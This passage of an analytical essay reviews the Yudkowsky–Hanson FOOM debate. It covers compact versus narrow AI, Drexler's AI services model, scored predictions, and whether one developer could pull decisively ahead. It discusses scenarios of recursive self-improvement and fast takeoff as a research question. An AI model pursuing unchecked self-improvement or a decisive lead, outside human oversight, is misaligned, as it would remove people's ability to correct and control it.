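Models have been useful long before being able to do everything, so the actual path lies somewhere between these two. The length of the transition depends on the gap between a model that can do a few valuable jobs and one that can do nearly all of them. If closing that gap takes 100,000 times as much training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, the transition takes about seven years, or less if methods also improve.

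### Takeoff under the three pictures

A sudden takeoff is most likely if general intelligence is compact, because improving the one method that handles every task would improve performance on all of them at once. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* argues that the returns to making such a system smarter would grow much faster than for a system made of narrow methods. Higher returns would attract more money and researchers, which would speed up progress further.

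With narrow methods, progress in one field may do little for the next, and the gains within a field shrink. Say an insurer's forecasts are off by 10%, and each round of work halves the error. The first round removes five percentage points, and all later rounds together can't remove more than another five. The essay concludes that takeoff would be much slower, and that strongly superhuman systems might never be worth their cost. But it warns that a slightly better forecast can be worth a lot of money in a market where the winner takes most of the profit. One commenter suggested that the value of better predictions might rise steeply until an AI matches its human competitors and level off after it passes them.

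That slow forecast fits a fixed collection of solvers better than it fits a generator, because a better generator can learn new fields faster. A commenter pointed out that even a compact system would need some knowledge that doesn't transfer, since learning particular chess positions doesn't help with Go.

Another reader asked why an AI couldn't learn all the fields in parallel. If M takes ten days to learn each of 1,000 fields, one machine would need about 27 years to learn them all, but 1,000 machines would need only ten days. A generator could therefore produce a jump almost as sudden as a compact system could, if its owner had enough computers and every field allowed quick tests. Many fields don't, so Clemmensen's proposal suggests a staggered arrival, sudden in the fields that allow quick tests and slower elsewhere.

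*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes an almost default story in which general superintelligence arrives soon after AI takes over AI research. It notes that AI companies have meanwhile narrowed their efforts towards coding and AI research. The default story is reasonable under the compact picture, because a better AI researcher is better at everything. Under the generator picture, automated researchers would still have to obtain data and feedback for each remaining field. They might find ways to need much less of both, but success at AI research wouldn't guarantee that.

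### Many services and no self-rewriting agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed another route to general AI. He argues that AI research consists of tasks, which AI systems can take over one by one. Different systems might design networks, prepare training data and test the results. Together they would produce better systems, including better ones for doing research. Drexler calls the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of services that covers nearly every task, including developing new services.

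In this arrangement, M is a service that never has to edit itself. People use it to help build a successor, which they can test before switching to it. The improvement is still recursive, but it happens across many systems and perhaps many companies. Drexler argues that by the time anyone could easily build a powerful self-modifying agent, the world would already have superhuman services, so the agent would add little.

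In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson noted that Drexler's argument is about how large a task one system should handle, while his own is about how large each innovation is. Critics of Drexler thought that efficiency would favour large, unified systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected separate services to come first but thought a single agent would eventually outperform them at most tasks, because systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems assembled from parts. Peter McCluskey, another critic, thought a cure for cancer might arrive hours or months later if people had to approve each intermediate goal than if an agent worked alone.

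Hanson answered by comparing AI systems to firms. Firms tend to keep work in-house only when it needs close coordination and buy the rest, rather than merging into the few giant companies Karl Marx expected. Hanson expected AI systems to follow a similar pattern and thought larger systems would need more internal structure. The comparison is helpful, but training one large model may save more than merging two ordinary firms.

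Soon after Drexler wrote, companies began training one general language model and adapting it to many jobs, instead of training a new system for each. In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one commenter argued that three big laboratories with three big models looked much more like unified agents than like Drexler's market, since copies of a model have the same memories and mostly the same values. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies did not coordinate or pursue long-term plans.

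METR's findings at Anthropic support part of Drexler's account. AI speeds up the research while people direct it, and no single program is rewriting itself. But much of this process happens inside one company, so even if Drexler is right about how recursive improvement works, he could be wrong about how widely its benefits spread.

### How the predictions turned out

In 2012 Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He asked experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come toward human level in the past 20 years. If a field had come a tenth of the way, it would need another 180 years at the same speed. He still held roughly this view when he spoke to AI Impacts in 2019, and said the recent boom looked much like earlier ones.

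The forecast's central assumption has done badly, although a few years is too short to fully judge a forecast of centuries. Hanson said the method works only while a field keeps using similar tools, people and incentives. Since then, general models have reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad and finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than a typical person. But Hanson suggested tracking how many jobs AI automates, and a system can pass many difficult tests long before employers reorganise work around it.

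In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson acknowledged that new AI systems did impressively well on a wide range of tasks with fairly simple designs. He still thought foom unlikely, partly because these systems had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement. That was fair at the time but no longer is, because AlphaEvolve has contributed to Gemini's training and METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Hanson also argued that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and that reason has held up better.

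*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in 2023, goes through the predictions in their debate and asks whose readers the next 15 years would have surprised more. These are its main verdicts:

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a human brain copied into software? | Probably AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
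| Can different AIs share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | More easily as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Mostly computing power and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need human knowledge? | Much less, with the right design | Very much | Unclear |

The essay gives Hanson a slight advantage, and its verdict on computing power is the most convincing. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Nobody can rule that out, because a far better algorithm may exist, but the guess was a poor guide to how progress would come. Yudkowsky later attributed the need for so much computing to the researchers' limitations.

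The conclusion about sharing is much less certain. The essay points out that people can average the learned numbers of two related image generators and get a sensible result. One commenter replied that this doesn't work for language models in general, and that two of them can hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output. Another said that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

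On human knowledge, the essay contrasts AlphaGo Zero with language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written. It also claims that the programs that played StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. DeepMind's StarCraft program learned from human games first, but OpenAI's Dota program started from random play, with rewards and some other aids that people designed. The evidence from games therefore supports Yudkowsky a little more than the essay allows.

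Yudkowsky has since claimed credit for predicting that simple designs would work across many fields, and said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued. The essay's author searched the debate and found only the related prediction that human-level AI would have broad abilities. A commenter proposed a simpler score that puts Yudkowsky ahead on short timelines and general designs, and Hanson ahead on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. That division seems fair, and events since 2023 have strengthened the case for both halves.

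### Can one developer stay far ahead?

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that if Hanson was right, no single laboratory should be able to pull far ahead of everyone else. So far none has done so for long. GPT-4 had no clear equal among public models for about a year after its release in March 2023, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since overtaken one another several times. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average only about three months behind the best models overall.

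This is good evidence against an early runaway lead, but it has two gaps. Makers of open models can study published methods and train on the output of stronger models, so their staying close behind doesn't show that they could take the lead. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and METR's figure for Anthropic depended partly on three of these.

A three-month delay also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the leading models gain 15 points a year on some index, so that a rival three months behind trails by about four points. If progress became ten times as fast, the same rival would trail by almost 38 points. Yudkowsky defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts weeks or hours, so three months could be a decisive lead in his scenario even though it has been a minor one until now. That depends on whether rivals' research speeds up at the same time, which it might if they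 can buy or copy the models that caused the speedup.

### Evidence that both sides can claim

Hanson said that one large advance should hardly change anyone's mind, but two in a row would be stronger evidence against him. Language models are an obvious candidate for the second advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. Hanson's side can answer that these models improved through a long series of releases. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things.

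Both sides can cite language models as evidence because each view combines several predictions, and some can be right while others are wrong. Yudkowsky expected general methods to replace specialised designs, need little computing power or human knowledge, and give one project a decisive lead. Language models are general, but they need enormous computing power and vast amounts of human writing, and several companies have them. Hanson was right about the computing power, the human knowledge and several projects having them, but he did not expect such simple designs to do so much so soon.

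The acceleration at Anthropic is just as ambiguous. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI can speed up its own development, but a twofold speed-up over a year is far from a takeoff in weeks, and it relies on thousands of people and a worldwide supply of chips. Knowing whether the gap between the leader and its rivals is growing would help distinguish the two views. It would be evidence against Hanson's account if the leader's advantage kept widening while its best methods stayed secret. If several companies sped up together, AI progress could become very fast without producing the single winner that Yudkowsky predicted.
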